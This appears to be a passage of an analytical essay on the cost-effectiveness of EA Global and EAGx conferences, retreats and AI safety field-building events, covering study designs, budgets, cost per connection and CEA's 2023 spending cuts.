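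CEA's events team made a related point in its reply. It mainly wants EAGx to lead to new roles, opportunities and collaborators, and it thinks much of the value comes from a few people. It welcomed the study and called the null result useful, but didn't expect to change its account of how the conferences work. If major outcomes were as common among the 38 attendees in the Australian study as in Rodriguez's survey (about 4 percent), we would expect one or two, with about a 21 percent chance of none. Averages for such a small group are very weak evidence about rare successes.

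The study is therefore moderate evidence against large, lasting changes in how involved the typical attendee is, but almost no evidence about how many people find jobs. It is the only one of these evaluations with a comparison group, and it cost about 10,000 Australian dollars. The organizers had no obvious reason to want a null result about their own conference.

### Job records without a comparison group

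CEA's job record, which counted about 2,700 recent participants in high-impact jobs in 2025, comes closer to measuring careers. It uses public LinkedIn data, so nobody can inflate it by giving the conference too much credit.

Li and colleagues don't attribute the jobs in their record to CEA, and they note that many other programmes also help people change careers. They use the record to follow broad trends and expect it to be wrong about many individuals. It leaves out donations and jobs whose value is harder to recognize from a profile.

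The total can rise for reasons unrelated to conferences. If AI safety organizations hire twice as many people, some of the new staff will have attended an EA Global, whether or not it helped them. If CEA's programmes attract more ambitious graduates, more participants will find good jobs even if the programmes teach them nothing. The total can also fall because the record covers only people who took part in the previous three years. Someone who took part only in 2021 and kept the same job would count in 2024 but not in 2025.

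Li and colleagues think growth in 2025 mostly reflects programmes from 2023 and 2024, because finding a job takes time. This delay makes it harder to attribute a rise to any one event, since people may have attended two conferences, taken a course and joined a local group in the meantime.

The record doesn't include how many similar people found such jobs without taking part, and the total could be 2,700 whether that number is high or low. If 12 percent of participants and 11 percent of similar non-participants find such jobs, CEA's programmes account for at most a small part of the total. If only 3 percent of similar non-participants do, the programmes probably matter a great deal.

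### A test at the admission line

EA Global turns some applicants away, so CEA already has much of what it would need to find a comparison group. Applicants who are narrowly accepted should closely resemble those who are narrowly rejected. CEA could compare the two groups' jobs two years later by linking its application and attendance records to LinkedIn profiles, so nobody would have to answer a survey.

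The comparison would be easiest if reviewers scored every application, but CEA may not have done this in the past. Rodriguez says that CEA usually gives a lot of weight to experience in a relevant field and also considers familiarity with effective altruism, so rejected applicants may differ from accepted ones in several ways. With scores, an analyst could check whether the share of applicants in AI safety jobs jumps at the admission cutoff, which would suggest that admission made a difference, rather than just rising gradually with the score.

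Some accepted applicants don't go, and some rejected ones go to an EAGx or get in the following year. Leaving these people out would bias the comparison, because someone might cancel after finding a job. The analyst should compare everyone accepted with everyone rejected, then adjust for the difference in attendance. Suppose 80 percent of accepted applicants and 10 percent of rejected ones attend a conference that year. If the accepted group ends up with 3 percentage points more people in AI safety jobs, the effect of attending is about 3 ÷ 0.7, or 4.3 points.

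The main difficulty is the number of people. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the approximate size of each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share hired without admission and p₂ the share hired with it. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding an effect where there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 10 to 13 percent:

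n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

| Share hired without admission | Share hired with admission | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% | 13% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 40% | 30 |

The true effect on hiring could well be no larger than the assumed 3 points if about 4 percent of attendees have a major outcome, since not all of these outcomes are jobs and some would have happened anyway. CEA would need several years of data to find 1,770 people just above the admission line. If a tenth of the 2,943 people at EA Global in 2025 had only just got in, that would be about 290 a year, and the study would take six years. Adding EAGx attendees on the same assumption would cut this to about three. Restricting the study to people who want to work in AI safety would lengthen it, as would adjusting for the gradual rise in hiring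 with applicants' scores.

Fodor and Tidmarsh proposed a smaller version that would admit a random half of around 60 borderline applicants and pay everyone to complete a survey six months later. A lottery makes the two groups more alike than an admission cutoff does. But with 30 people in each group, the study could not reliably detect a rise in hiring smaller than one from 10 to 40 percent. CEA could instead hold such a lottery at every conference and combine the results over several years.

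CEA would learn only about borderline applicants, even from a large study. A commenter on the Australian study pointed out that the most committed people would never be near the line, and that they may gain more or less from a conference than borderline applicants do. The commenter suggested instead accepting 30 more people than there are places and then excluding 30 at random, which could mean turning away speakers and volunteers. One of the study's authors thought excluding highly qualified people would be too great a loss. Another commenter thought the loss would be well worth it if the study produced a good answer about the value of these events.

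Rejection can also discourage applicants. Some people have described feeling inadequate and losing interest in the movement after CEA turned them down. If rejection leads applicants to stop looking for AI safety work, accepted applicants will do better by comparison, even if they got nothing from the conference. The study would then overestimate what the field would lose if CEA stopped holding conferences, because nobody would be rejected either.

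Attendees could also be compared with people who were accepted but didn't attend, which wouldn't require rejecting anyone. Fodor and Tidmarsh contacted such people but found too few to analyse separately. One of the two researchers suggested pooling them across all EA Global and EAGx conferences for a few years. Many will have cancelled for reasons related to their careers, such as a new job or an exam, so CEA would need to ask why they cancelled. People who missed the conference because of illness or a cancelled flight would make a fairly good comparison group, though there would be far fewer of them.

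## What a conference costs per attendee and per connection

EA Global London 2023 cost £1,953,970, or about £1,300 for each of its roughly 1,500 attendees. CEA (2023) published the budget partly because people in the movement had asked why its conferences were so expensive.

| Item | Cost | Per attendee |
|---|---|---|
| Catering | £739,680 | £493 |
| Venue | £532,918 | £355 |
| Audiovisual and video recording | £170,976 | £114 |
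| Travel grants | £110,000 | £73 |
| Printing and signage | £106,658 | £71 |
| Production company | £98,810 | £66 |
| Furniture hire | £33,611 | £22 |
| Other, such as Wi-Fi and the meeting app | £161,317 | £108 |

Catering and venue together came to £1.27 million, or 65 percent of the total. CEA suggests reading them as one cost, because large venues put many of their own charges under catering. Most venues make customers use an in-house caterer, which usually sets a minimum spend. CEA suspects venues mark up the food so they can quote a low price for the rooms, since a customer who sees the catering bill later may feel it is too late to switch. At the venue for its Boston conference later that year, a cup of tea cost $8, lunch $55 and dinner $65. CEA expected to pay $550,000 there for three meals and a few snacks.

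Recording is expensive too. Suppliers charge CEA $1,000 to rent one laptop for a week and about $1,000 a day for each technician. But cutting all the audiovisual work in London would have saved less than a tenth of the budget. Most of the money went on a venue and food for 1,500 people. Few venues are suitable for a conference of that size, and in the Bay Area CEA knew of four it would consider.

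### Costs outside the budget

The London budget doesn't include staff salaries, software or office space, which CEA estimates would add about 25 percent. That brings the total to £2.44 million, or about £1,630 per attendee.

CEA's travel grants work out at £73 per attendee, and attendees without a grant paid for their own trains, flights and hotels. If CEA had given no grants, its cost per attendee would have been lower, but the same journeys would have cost just as much.

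Attendees' time is probably the largest missing cost. If each of the 1,596 people at the 2025 London conference spent 20 hours there, the total was about 32,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth $1.6 million, more than the roughly $1.36 million the conference cost CEA after ticket income. In *A reflection on EA Global London*, Harling acknowledges that attendees put in far more hours than his team does. Some of that time would otherwise have been leisure, which also has value. A father of two, commenting on the 2023 budget, wrote that giving up a whole weekend was one reason he had skipped London, and that it mattered much more to him than a $200 difference in the ticket price.

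In 2024, CEA's three EA Global conferences cost about $1,600 per attendee gross and $1,300 net of ticket income. The net figure is the right one for a donor who wants to know how much of CEA's money each place uses. For the field as a whole, the gross figure is better, because attendees could have spent their ticket money on something else. CEA subsidizes tickets because many of the people who could gain most are students or unemployed, and because senior attendees may give more help than they receive.

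Both figures are averages, so they are the wrong ones to use when deciding whether to admit one more person. If only catering and travel grants had risen with attendance in London, an additional attendee would have cost about £570, less than half the average. The marginal cost could be close to zero if CEA had not yet reached the caterer's minimum spend, or very high if one more person meant renting a bigger hall. CEA has heard that some people it would like to see don't apply because they fear their place isn't worth the money. If they are thinking of the average cost, they are probably overestimating how much their attendance would add to the total. The full cost does matter when CEA decides whether to hold the conference at all.

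Herbert reports that the 2025 Amsterdam conference cost €387 per attendee, down from €586 at the previous Dutch conference, in Utrecht in 2024. He credits marketing with bringing in more people to share fixed costs such as the venue. Attendance rose from 380 to 517, which would have cut the cost per attendee to about €431 if total spending had stayed the same. The rest of the fall came from a drop in total spending, from about €223,000 to €200,000. Herbert's best guess is that marketing explains about a third of the growth in applications, so it can account for only part of the rise in attendance.

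### Cost per connection

Dividing the cost of an event by its connection count gives the cost per connection. Because CEA estimates the count by multiplying attendance by the survey average, attendance cancels out:

cost per connection = cost per attendee ÷ average connections per respondent

EA Global in 2024 had 2,870 attendees at $1,600 each, for a total of about $4.6 million. Divided by 27,000 connections, that is $170 per connection, or $138 using the net cost. The gross cost may have been slightly lower, because CEA received about $675,000 from attendees and reports that this covered 16 percent of costs. That implies a total of $4.2 million, or about $156 per connection.

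Larger errors probably make the cost per connection look too low, since CEA wrote in *The best EA Global yet?* that it expected its method to overestimate connections. If a third of attendees answered the survey and the rest made half as many connections each, the gross cost would be about $255 per connection. If CEA left out staff and overhead in 2024, as it did in the 2023 budget, adding them would raise the original $170 to about $213.

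Three EAGx conferences report lower costs, although their budgets don't cover the same things.

| Event | Cost per connection | What the budget includes |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global 2024 | $170 gross, $138 net | Probably no CEA salaries or overhead |
| EAGx Cambridge 2023 | £53 ($67) | Organizers' pay and limited travel grants |
| EAGx Mexico City 2025 | About $70 | Organizers' pay and travel support |
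| EAGx Amsterdam 2025 | About €39 (roughly $45) | Mostly venue, catering and contractors |

The organizers of EAGxCambridge estimated that it led to about 4,200 connections. Excluding their own pay, the cost was £43.46 per connection. They consider this figure fairer for comparison with other conferences, because most leave out organizers' pay. They attribute the low cost partly to the event's size and length and partly to limiting travel grants. They also caution that unpaid volunteers make all such figures look better than they should.

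The Mexico City budget is the most detailed of the three. EAGxCDMX (2025) reports that the conference cost $120,849 for 182 people, or $664 each. Travel support took a third of the money and organizers' pay 30 percent, while food and venue took only 31 percent, about half their share in London. Leaving out organizers' pay would lower the cost per connection from $70 to about $49. In 2023 and 2024, the team halved the total number of connections so that two people who named each other counted as one, but in 2025 it adopted CEA's method. The old method would have given about $141 per connection. The team had less money for travel than in the previous year, and around 50 applicants cancelled for lack of funding. The cost per connection does not reflect their absence, because they cost the conference almost nothing.

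Dividing Amsterdam's cost of €387 per attendee by ten connections gives about €39 per connection. Herbert was co-director of the Dutch effective altruism organization at the time, and it is unclear whether the budget includes any of his salary.

EAGx teams can often use cheap university buildings, but their attendees probably meet fewer people who might hire them. The connection count doesn't reflect that difference, so the table doesn't show that an EAGx advances careers at less than half the price of an EA Global.

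A rough conversion suggests that a career outcome costs far more than a connection. At the AI Safety Europe Retreat, participants reported about one research collaboration per 34 connections. If that ratio held at EA Global, where a connection costs $170, each reported collaboration would cost about $5,800. If collaborations were five times rarer there, which is quite possible, each would cost about $29,000. Neither figure accounts for collaborations that would have started anyway.

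### Conferences against retreats

CEA has compared conferences and retreats by cost per connection. In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, Rodriguez looked at the EAGx conferences of late 2022 and seven retreats. The conferences cost about $2.6 million and the retreats about $190,000. Including CEA staff time and organizers' time, the totals were $3.14 million and $203,000.

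| Cost | EAGx | Retreats | Retreats ÷ EAGx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | $880 | $1,573 | 1.8 |
| Per connection | $152 | $310 | 2.0 |
| Per impactful connection | $378 | $797 | 2.1 |
| Per impact point, from his scoring of written answers | $1,219 | $1,711 | 1.4 |

Rodriguez weighted the plain connections at 40 percent, the points at 40 percent, and the impactful connections at 20 percent. He concluded that EAGx conferences were about 1.8 times as cost-effective as the retreats.

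The last three rows include an adjustment for events that would have happened without CEA. Rodriguez asked organizers whether they would have looked for money elsewhere, and whether they would have run the same event, a different one or none. From their answers, he estimated that 16 percent of the EAGx conferences' value and 35 percent of the retreats' value would have come about anyway, and he credited CEA only with the rest. For example, if an event costs $10,000 and produces 100 connections, each connection costs $100. If there was a 50 percent chance that someone else would have paid for it, CEA gets credit for 50 connections at $200 each.

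This makes sense if CEA wants to know what its own grants added. It is less useful for deciding which kind of event gives the field better value, because when CEA pays, the other funder can spend its $10,000 on something else. Rodriguez warns other funders about this, since the retreats got a larger deduction partly because those funders exist. If he assumes all the events were equally likely to happen without CEA, EAGx's advantage falls from 1.8 to about 1.5.

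Attendees reported 7.1 connections per person at EAGx and 6.8 at the retreats, so the difference in cost per connection comes mostly from the difference in cost per person. Rodriguez noticed that his overall result of 1.8 was almost the same as the cost ratio of 1.78, and took this as evidence of increasing returns to scale. But the similar counts may reflect the measure more than the events, because time limits how many connections people can make at both, however well they get to know each other.

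### Whether the EAGx figures include an online event

Rodriguez lists five in-person conferences as the source of his EAGx figures, but his averages evidently also include EAGxVirtual, which CEA held online in the same period. Averaging five in-person events at 7.8 connections with one online event at 3.7 gives 7.1, the figure he used. The same calculation for impactful connections, with 3.3 in person and 1.5 online, gives his figure of 3.0.

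The attendance total of 3,568 probably includes the online event too. *Progress Open Thread* (2022), a forum page where attendees shared what they got out of EAGxVirtual, puts its attendance at almost 900. If all 3,568 people had attended in person, they would have made about 23,400 connections after the 16 percent deduction. With 900 of them online, the total would be about 20,300, which is closer to the 20,667 that Rodriguez reports.

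This matters because an online attendee cost only $50 to $80. Excluding the 900 online attendees and their small share of the spending leaves about 2,670 people, who cost around $1,150 each instead of $880. The retreats would then cost 1.4 times as much per person as the in-person conferences, instead of 1.8 times. Each connection at the in-person conferences would cost about $176, still well below the retreats' $310. One reason to doubt the $1,150 figure is that it exceeds the $300 to $900 that CEA gives as the usual range for in-person EAGx conferences, though that range leaves out staff costs and these conferences were expensive.

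Without the online event, EAGx attendees averaged 1.1 points, or about 0.92 after the deduction, the same as the retreats' average. But when Rodriguez capped the 18 highest scores, all from EAGx, the cost per point was $1,639 for EAGx and $1,724 for the retreats. Since the retreats cost much more per person, they must have produced more of the smaller outcomes per person to come this close.

### Caveats and cheaper retreats

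Rodriguez was about 75 percent confident that EAGx conferences were more cost-effective than retreats. He thought the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.7 to 3, and gave at least a 10 percent chance that the retreats were better. He limited the conclusion to events meant to build a community. He expected a retreat to work better for a small group that needs to agree on goals or form close relationships, and he advised against judging such retreats by their connections.

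Some people who had been to both kinds of event disagreed with the result. The executive director of a charity in the movement wrote that he would skip every conference to attend one summit on effective giving, which he found about ten times as valuable as what he would otherwise have done. He already knew most of the people he needed to and wanted to know them better. Rodriguez replied that community-building events weren't mainly for people like him. A student looking for a first job in AI safety is closer to the intended audience, but a researcher choosing a long-term collaborator might be more like the director.

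Others thought CEA had compared conferences with unusually expensive retreats. Herbert's organization in the Netherlands had run four retreats, and the most expensive of the first three cost €260 per person, excluding staff time. Participants made 4.6 connections on average, so those three retreats cost at most about €57 per connection. CEA's retreats cost $217 per connection and its EAGx conferences over $100, counting only direct costs and making no deduction. The Dutch retreats ran from late Friday to Sunday afternoon, and participants paid for their own travel. Another organizer reported a maximum of about €160 per person. Rodriguez agreed that the retreats he had studied were on the expensive side, partly because they were longer and included travel grants, and said that "keep retreats cheap" was another reasonable conclusion.

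This is a strong objection to using his result as a general rule. A €260 retreat and a $1,573 one differ in cost much more than the average retreat and the average EAGx conference do. An organizer of an AI safety retreat could probably save more by choosing a cheap house near a train station than by switching to a conference.

*Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)*, published by Fieldbuilding Blog in December 2025, still cites the comparison in arguing that most community retreats aren't worth their cost, and that EAGx conferences and one-day summits are better value per person and per connection. One commenter objected that retreats and conferences produce different kinds of results, which aren't interchangeable. The author replied that a community with the capacity for only one event a year should still choose a summit.

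### The cheapest connections

Minimizing cost per connection alone would mean no longer holding conferences. A commenter on the 2023 budget suggested that the $2,000 spent on one EA Global attendee could pay for an evening at a central London pub for about 100 people. If each of them made two connections, the cost would be $10 per connection. Rodriguez replied that speakers and experts will travel to address hundreds of people but not a small group, and that people looking for new opportunities need to talk to a wide range of people.

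Online events are nearly as cheap. EAGxVirtual cost $50 to $80 per person, and attendees made an average of 3.7 connections, so each connection cost about $14 to $22. Rodriguez called it by far the most cost-effective event his programme had run in that half-year, and it has no real limit on attendance. One commenter thought this could be the most important finding of the analysis and that it belonged in the summary rather than an appendix. Online conferences are also open to people who can't travel or leave their children for a weekend.

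CEA has not moved everything online. Eli Nathan, who wrote the 2023 budget post, thought people were much less likely to make a big career change, such as leaving a PhD, after an online event. He presented this as an intuition, but the points support it a little. Online attendees made 47 percent as many connections as in-person attendees but got only 36 percent as many points.

Attendees' time is another reason. A commenter guessed that an online conference takes about half as much time as an in-person one. Since it also produces about half as many connections, the two would be roughly equal in connections per hour. The table adds the value of attendees' time to the cost of the event, assuming 20 hours and $1,150 per person for an in-person conference and 10 hours and $65 per person for an online one.

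| Value of an hour | In person, per connection | Online, per connection |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $147 | $18 |
| $50 | $276 | $153 |
| $200 | $660 | $558 |

The online event costs about an eighth as much as the in-person event if attendees' time is treated as free, but only about 15 percent less if their time is worth $200 an hour. At that rate, modestly better connections could make the in-person event better value for senior researchers. Including travel, which the calculation leaves out, would favor the online event.

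CEA now uses online events mainly to reach newcomers. Li and colleagues report that attendance at these events rose from 1,230 in 2024 to 2,630 in 2025. In CEA's model of how people become involved, online attendees are at the same early stage as people who click a link in its newsletter. EAGx attendees are one stage further along, and EA Global attendees are two stages further along.

### Pricing events in research years

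The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, estimated in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) how much useful research its events for machine-learning professionals would produce. It measured this in quality-adjusted research years rather than connections. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them).

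For each participant, the model adds up research over the 60 years after the event:

research years = W × A × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

W is a weight for the person's role and A is their ability. The benefit of an event is the total with the event minus the total without it. Almost all of the benefit comes from participants moving slightly towards research that the center considers more relevant, not from participants finding jobs.

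The center applied the model to a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and to a prize competition for detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in an AI system. For comparison, it estimated the value of paying a very able scientist or PhD student to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | Research years | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
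| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

The social cost about $15 per person, which implies roughly 350 attendees and 0.43 research years each, or about five months of safety research. The center counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The average covers people with very different weights: a professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or a current PhD student counts as a tenth of one. A few professors who change direction slightly can therefore produce most of the total, even if it is hard to believe that a party adds five months of research to a typical guest's career.

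The model improves on cost per connection by accounting for who attends, what they would have worked on anyway, and the organizers' labor. But most of its inputs are guesses. The center describes them as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone", and says that staff arrived at most of them after a short moment of thought. To estimate the effect on people's research topics, staff asked practitioners for their beliefs and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They also assumed that research loses 20 percent of its value for each year of delay, which greatly reduces all the totals but hardly changes the ranking of the events.

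The guess about research topics matters most. The center notes that two plausible views of how relevant different topics are could change the result by a factor of more than 1,000. If the social shifted people's research by a thousandth as much as the center assumed, a research year would cost about $35,000, more than the model's estimate for funding a PhD student. The center recommends that future evaluations compare participants' research records before and after an event with those of a control group. Since most researchers publish their work, an evaluator could do much of this comparison without a survey.

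## How CEA justified the 2023 spending cuts

CEA's most expensive conference, EA Global San Francisco in 2022, cost $3.6 million. In August 2023, CEA said it wanted each future EA Global to cost no more than $2 million. It expected the cheaper conferences to keep much of their value. Its evidence included the connections and meetings at an event where it had stopped serving dinner.

### From $3.6 million to a $2 million target

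Before the cuts, CEA's total spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, while its staff grew only from 24 to 34 people. CEA later wrote that this had left it with too few people to improve its programmes or make them more cost-effective.

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism. In December, CEA warned attendees that it would probably spend less on events. Besides the "FTX situation", it mentioned that Open Philanthropy had less money, partly because the stock market had fallen, and that funders now had more projects to choose from. CEA expected to pay for less travel and fewer meals, and thought it might charge high earners more and go back to unpaid volunteers. It said it might also have to turn away people it would previously have admitted.

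The cuts took time because CEA had booked the venues for its 2023 Bay Area and London conferences before FTX collapsed. It booked the Boston venue afterwards, having checked that the conference still made sense. Eli Nathan, who wrote the August 2023 post, regretted not thinking harder about that decision and wasn't very confident it was right.

CEA was also between chief executives and tried to avoid changes that would be hard for the next one to reverse. CEA (2023) says it cut event spending largely by passing less money on to others, not by dismissing staff. Across the whole organization, CEA expected to spend $4.8 to $5.8 million less in 2023 than in 2022.

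In the August post, CEA said it would make EA Global cheaper by serving about three meals per conference instead of five or six, choosing cheaper venues, recording fewer talks, negotiating harder and giving out less travel money. It also considered holding two conferences a year instead of three. Smaller conferences didn't seem to save enough per person, and CEA worried that some of the best-connected people would not travel to cheaper cities. Nathan thought CEA could "retain a significant proportion of the value at ~75% of the cost".

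### Scarce money and small losses

CEA gave two reasons for the cuts. In December, it said it had less money. In August, it added that cheaper conferences would keep nearly all, or at least a large part, of their value. A severe enough shortage of money may force CEA to cut things that are well worth their cost, but it should make cuts that lose almost no value regardless of its budget.

The first reason is easy to believe, but commenters on the December notice disagreed about what it implied. One commenter, Buck, argued that Open Philanthropy had enough money to keep funding causes focused on the long-term future at current rates for at least a decade, and was holding money back because it expected to find better uses for it later. He therefore thought the movement should decide how much to spend on EA Global by comparing it with those later uses, not by looking at one year's budget.

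Another commenter replied that the loss of FTX's money was a long-term problem. They argued that either funders had been giving EA Global too little, or it made sense to give it less now that the movement had lost so much of the money it expected. A third commenter thought a donor who could support an organization for ten years was far more valuable than one who spent everything at once.

The replies give good reason to spend less in total, but not to make any particular cut. To choose between cutting dinners and cutting travel grants, CEA would still need to know roughly how much value each added.

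### What 75 percent of the cost requires

If a conference costs 75 percent as much as before, its value per dollar rises only if it keeps more than 75 percent of its value. Value per dollar would rise by a fifth if the conference kept 90 percent of its value, and fall by a fifth if it kept 60 percent. Nathan's "significant proportion" could mean either 90 or 60 percent.

The threshold is higher if attendees' time counts as a cost, because a cheaper conference takes up just as much of it. Suppose CEA spends $2,000 per attendee and cuts this to $1,500, while each attendee gives up 30 hours, including travel, worth $50 an hour. The total cost falls from $3,500 to $3,000:

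share of value needed = (1,500 + 1,500) ÷ (1,500 + 2,000) ≈ 86 percent

The table shows the threshold for other values of an attendee's time.

| Value of one attendee's time | Share of value the cheaper conference must keep |
|---|---|
| $0 | 75% |
| $500 | 80% |
| $1,500 | 86% |
| $3,000 | 90% |
| $8,000 | 95% |

A cheaper but noticeably worse conference could still be a better deal for a student with a free weekend, but for a senior researcher, saving $500 is a bad idea if it makes the conference even 6 percent less useful.

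A rise in value per dollar would not be enough to justify a cut either. Suppose one person's attendance is worth $10,000 to the world and costs CEA $2,000, and a cut saves $500 but loses 10 percent of the value. Leaving attendees' time aside, value per dollar rises from 5 to 6, but CEA has given up $1,000 of value to save $500. That is worthwhile only if each dollar saved does at least $2 worth of good somewhere else. It might, for example if CEA can use the money to admit more people at the new price. As Buck argued, whether the cut is right depends on what else the money could buy.

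### The conference without dinners

CEA's most specific evidence that cuts would do little harm came from the 2023 Bay Area conference, where it didn't serve dinner on Saturday or Sunday. Nathan wrote that this seemed to make the event a bit worse, "but not massively so". In a footnote, he added that the numbers of connections and booked meetings were "not very different" from those at events with dinner. He didn't give the numbers or say which events he compared.

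Some of the figures are available elsewhere. Bay Area respondents reported an average of 11.5 connections, compared with 9.72 across all three EA Globals that year. Their average likelihood-to-recommend (LTR) score was 8.54, slightly below the overall 8.70. These results show no sign of a large loss of connections, and the lower LTR score fits Nathan's impression that the event was a bit worse.

But even a fairly valuable dinner might not show up in such a comparison. CEA doesn't publish the standard deviation of its connection counts, which measures how much they differ between people. If it is 8 and each of two events has 500 replies, the margin of error for the difference between their averages is:

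1.96 × 8 × √(2 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.0 connection per person

A difference smaller than this could easily be due to chance. The true difference would need to be about 1.4 connections to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

Dinner at the Oakland Marriott, CEA's Bay Area venue that year, averaged about $80 a head, so two dinners would have cost $160, or 8 percent of a conference costing $2,000 per person. If value rises in proportion to connections and attendees make about ten each, the dinners would need to add 0.8 connections per person to match the rest of the conference in value for money. CEA's comparison would probably have missed an effect of that size. It could show that dinners were not enormously valuable, but not whether they were worth their price or worth nothing.

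The events also differed in city, venue and attendees, and CEA was becoming stricter about travel grants. The Bay Area conference took place after FTX's collapse, which may have affected who came and what they wanted to talk about. Average connections can change a lot for reasons other than dinners. The Bay Area average fell from 11.5 in 2023 to 9.05 in 2024, though CEA apparently served no weekend dinners in either year. That fall is about three times the 0.8 connections that would have justified the dinners.

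Booked meetings are less noisy because the app records them for everyone, but they are a poor measure of what a dinner adds because people there mostly meet by sitting next to each other. The connection count should include those conversations, but it leaves out time spent with people the attendee already knew, which could matter more to a collaboration than another new contact.

CEA could have learned more from a small experiment. It could have given a random half of attendees a dinner ticket, then asked everyone the next morning whom they had talked to after 6 p.m. and whether anything useful had come of it. The comparison would have been imperfect, because people without tickets would also have lost the company of those at the dinner, but both groups would have been at the same conference.

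Another option is to sell dinner at cost. One commenter guessed that most people would choose a ticket with food if it were priced higher by the average cost of catering. If few people paid $80, that would be evidence for the cut, although attendees might undervalue dinners because part of the benefit goes to the people they talk to.

### Dinner as cheap meeting time

In December 2022, Buck had estimated the value of catered dinners. He guessed that a dinner was worth about as much as making the conference 20 minutes longer, since attendees would otherwise have to go and find food. At $30 per person, dinner therefore cost $90 per additional hour. He first thought EA Global cost about $4,000 per attendee for 20 hours of activity, or $200 an hour. He then remembered a figure closer to $2,000, or $100 an hour, which made dinner only slightly cheaper per hour than the rest of the event.

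He called this a quick estimate with very low confidence, and the price was too low. Other commenters put conference catering at $50 to $80 per meal. At $80, Buck's 20 extra minutes would cost $240 an hour, and dinner would have to add 48 minutes to match the average hourly cost of the whole event.

Cutting dinner may well have made attendees leave earlier. CEA said that most attendees at the 2023 Bay Area conference left at about 6 p.m. and didn't come back, whereas many stayed until closing time at 10 p.m. when dinner was served. If half of them would have stayed two hours longer, dinner would have added an average of one hour per person, at a cost of $80 per extra hour. CEA acknowledged this loss but still thought the saving was worth it.

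However, people may keep talking after they leave a conference at 6 p.m. The Bay Area venue had many restaurants nearby. A commenter who supported the cut had seen many outside dinners for people in the same field or profession at EAGx Oxford and EA Global London in 2022, even though catered dinner was available. An AI safety researcher might find dinner with eight colleagues more useful than dinner in a hall of a thousand people. A newcomer without a dinner invitation would probably lose more from the cut.

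Several commenters wanted CEA to save money elsewhere. One found one-to-one meetings valuable but draining, and by evening had almost no energy left to look for food. This person would rather have full catering in a worse venue, even a tent in a field 20 miles from Heathrow. Others were happy to bring trail mix or live on meal-replacement drinks.

Some also thought it must be cheaper for CEA to feed everyone than for attendees to buy their own meals, because CEA could buy in bulk. CEA replied that the venues' caterers charge far more than normal restaurants. One commenter who had thought the events team was "screwing up" now found its decision entirely reasonable. At the caterers' prices, skipping dinner at the venue does save money overall, though less than the amount CEA cuts from its budget. If an attendee spends $25 at a restaurant instead of eating an $80 catered dinner, CEA saves $80,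 but the combined saving is $55.

The venue contracts also limited how much CEA could cut. The caterers' minimum spend typically covered about three meals plus snacks and drinks. In Boston in 2023, the minimum was $540,000, only slightly less than CEA planned to spend, so dropping another meal would have saved almost nothing. Because CEA's plan of about three meals was close to the typical contractual minimum, it isn't evidence that CEA had found three to be the best number.

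### No price at which to stop

Nathan thought the team should, in theory, aim for "impact-adjusted plan changes per $". In the comments on the August 2023 post, someone asked how EA Global compared by that standard with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Nathan wasn't sure, because CEA had no particular measure of such changes.

Another commenter asked whether there was "not even a vague feel" for how cost-effective the conferences were, or a price above which CEA or Open Philanthropy would no longer think them worth holding. The post gives no such price. It says the conferences seem to have had a large effect in moving people into high-priority work, but doesn't estimate how many people moved or what that was worth.

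Without a price of that kind, it is hard to say whether $3.6 million was too much for the San Francisco conference or whether $2 million is the right target for its successors. Suppose a funder would pay $300,000 for each additional AI safety career. If the conference led to ten, it would be worth $3 million to the funder, less than the $3.6 million spent. If it led to 15, it would be worth $4.5 million and the spending would have been justified, but the connection count could easily be the same in both cases.

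Nathan came closest to putting a value on attendance when he explained why CEA subsidizes tickets. He wrote that attending might be worth $500 to the attendee and $1,000 including benefits to other people. He said he had made these numbers up, but taken literally, they would mean that a conference costing $1,500 or more per person was not worth holding.

One commenter wanted Open Philanthropy to explain what it thought it was buying, and felt uneasy about accepting a subsidy without knowing the reasoning. Another proposed using the event an attendee could organize with the same $2,000 as a benchmark, much as development economists compare aid programmes with giving people cash. A third thought higher ticket prices implied that CEA's funders either believed attendees did less for other people than they had previously thought, or had become more demanding about what they paid for, or both.

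CEA's statements fit the second explanation best. It never said it had come to think less of its conferences. The target of $2 million seems to reflect how much money was available and how far the team thought prices could fall. Those are sensible things for an events team to consider, but neither is an estimate of what the conferences are worth.

### Costs and scores after 2023

CEA met its target in the first year. It reported that each of the three EA Globals in 2024 cost less than $1.5 million.

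| Conferences | Gross cost per attendee | Net cost per attendee | LTR | Connections per attendee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, three events | About $2,000 | About $1,900 | 8.70 | 9.72 |
| 2024, three events | About $1,600 | About $1,300 | About 8.8 | About 9.4 |
| London 2025 | | About $850 | 9.07 | |

Gross cost per attendee fell by 20 percent in 2024, or slightly more after inflation, while attendees made about 97 percent as many connections as the year before. If each attendee's time is valued at $1,500, the cheaper conferences needed to keep 89 percent of their value to be as cost-effective as before. They comfortably met that threshold if connections measure value. If value depends on whether people find jobs and collaborators, the result is unknown because CEA hasn't published comparable figures for the two years.

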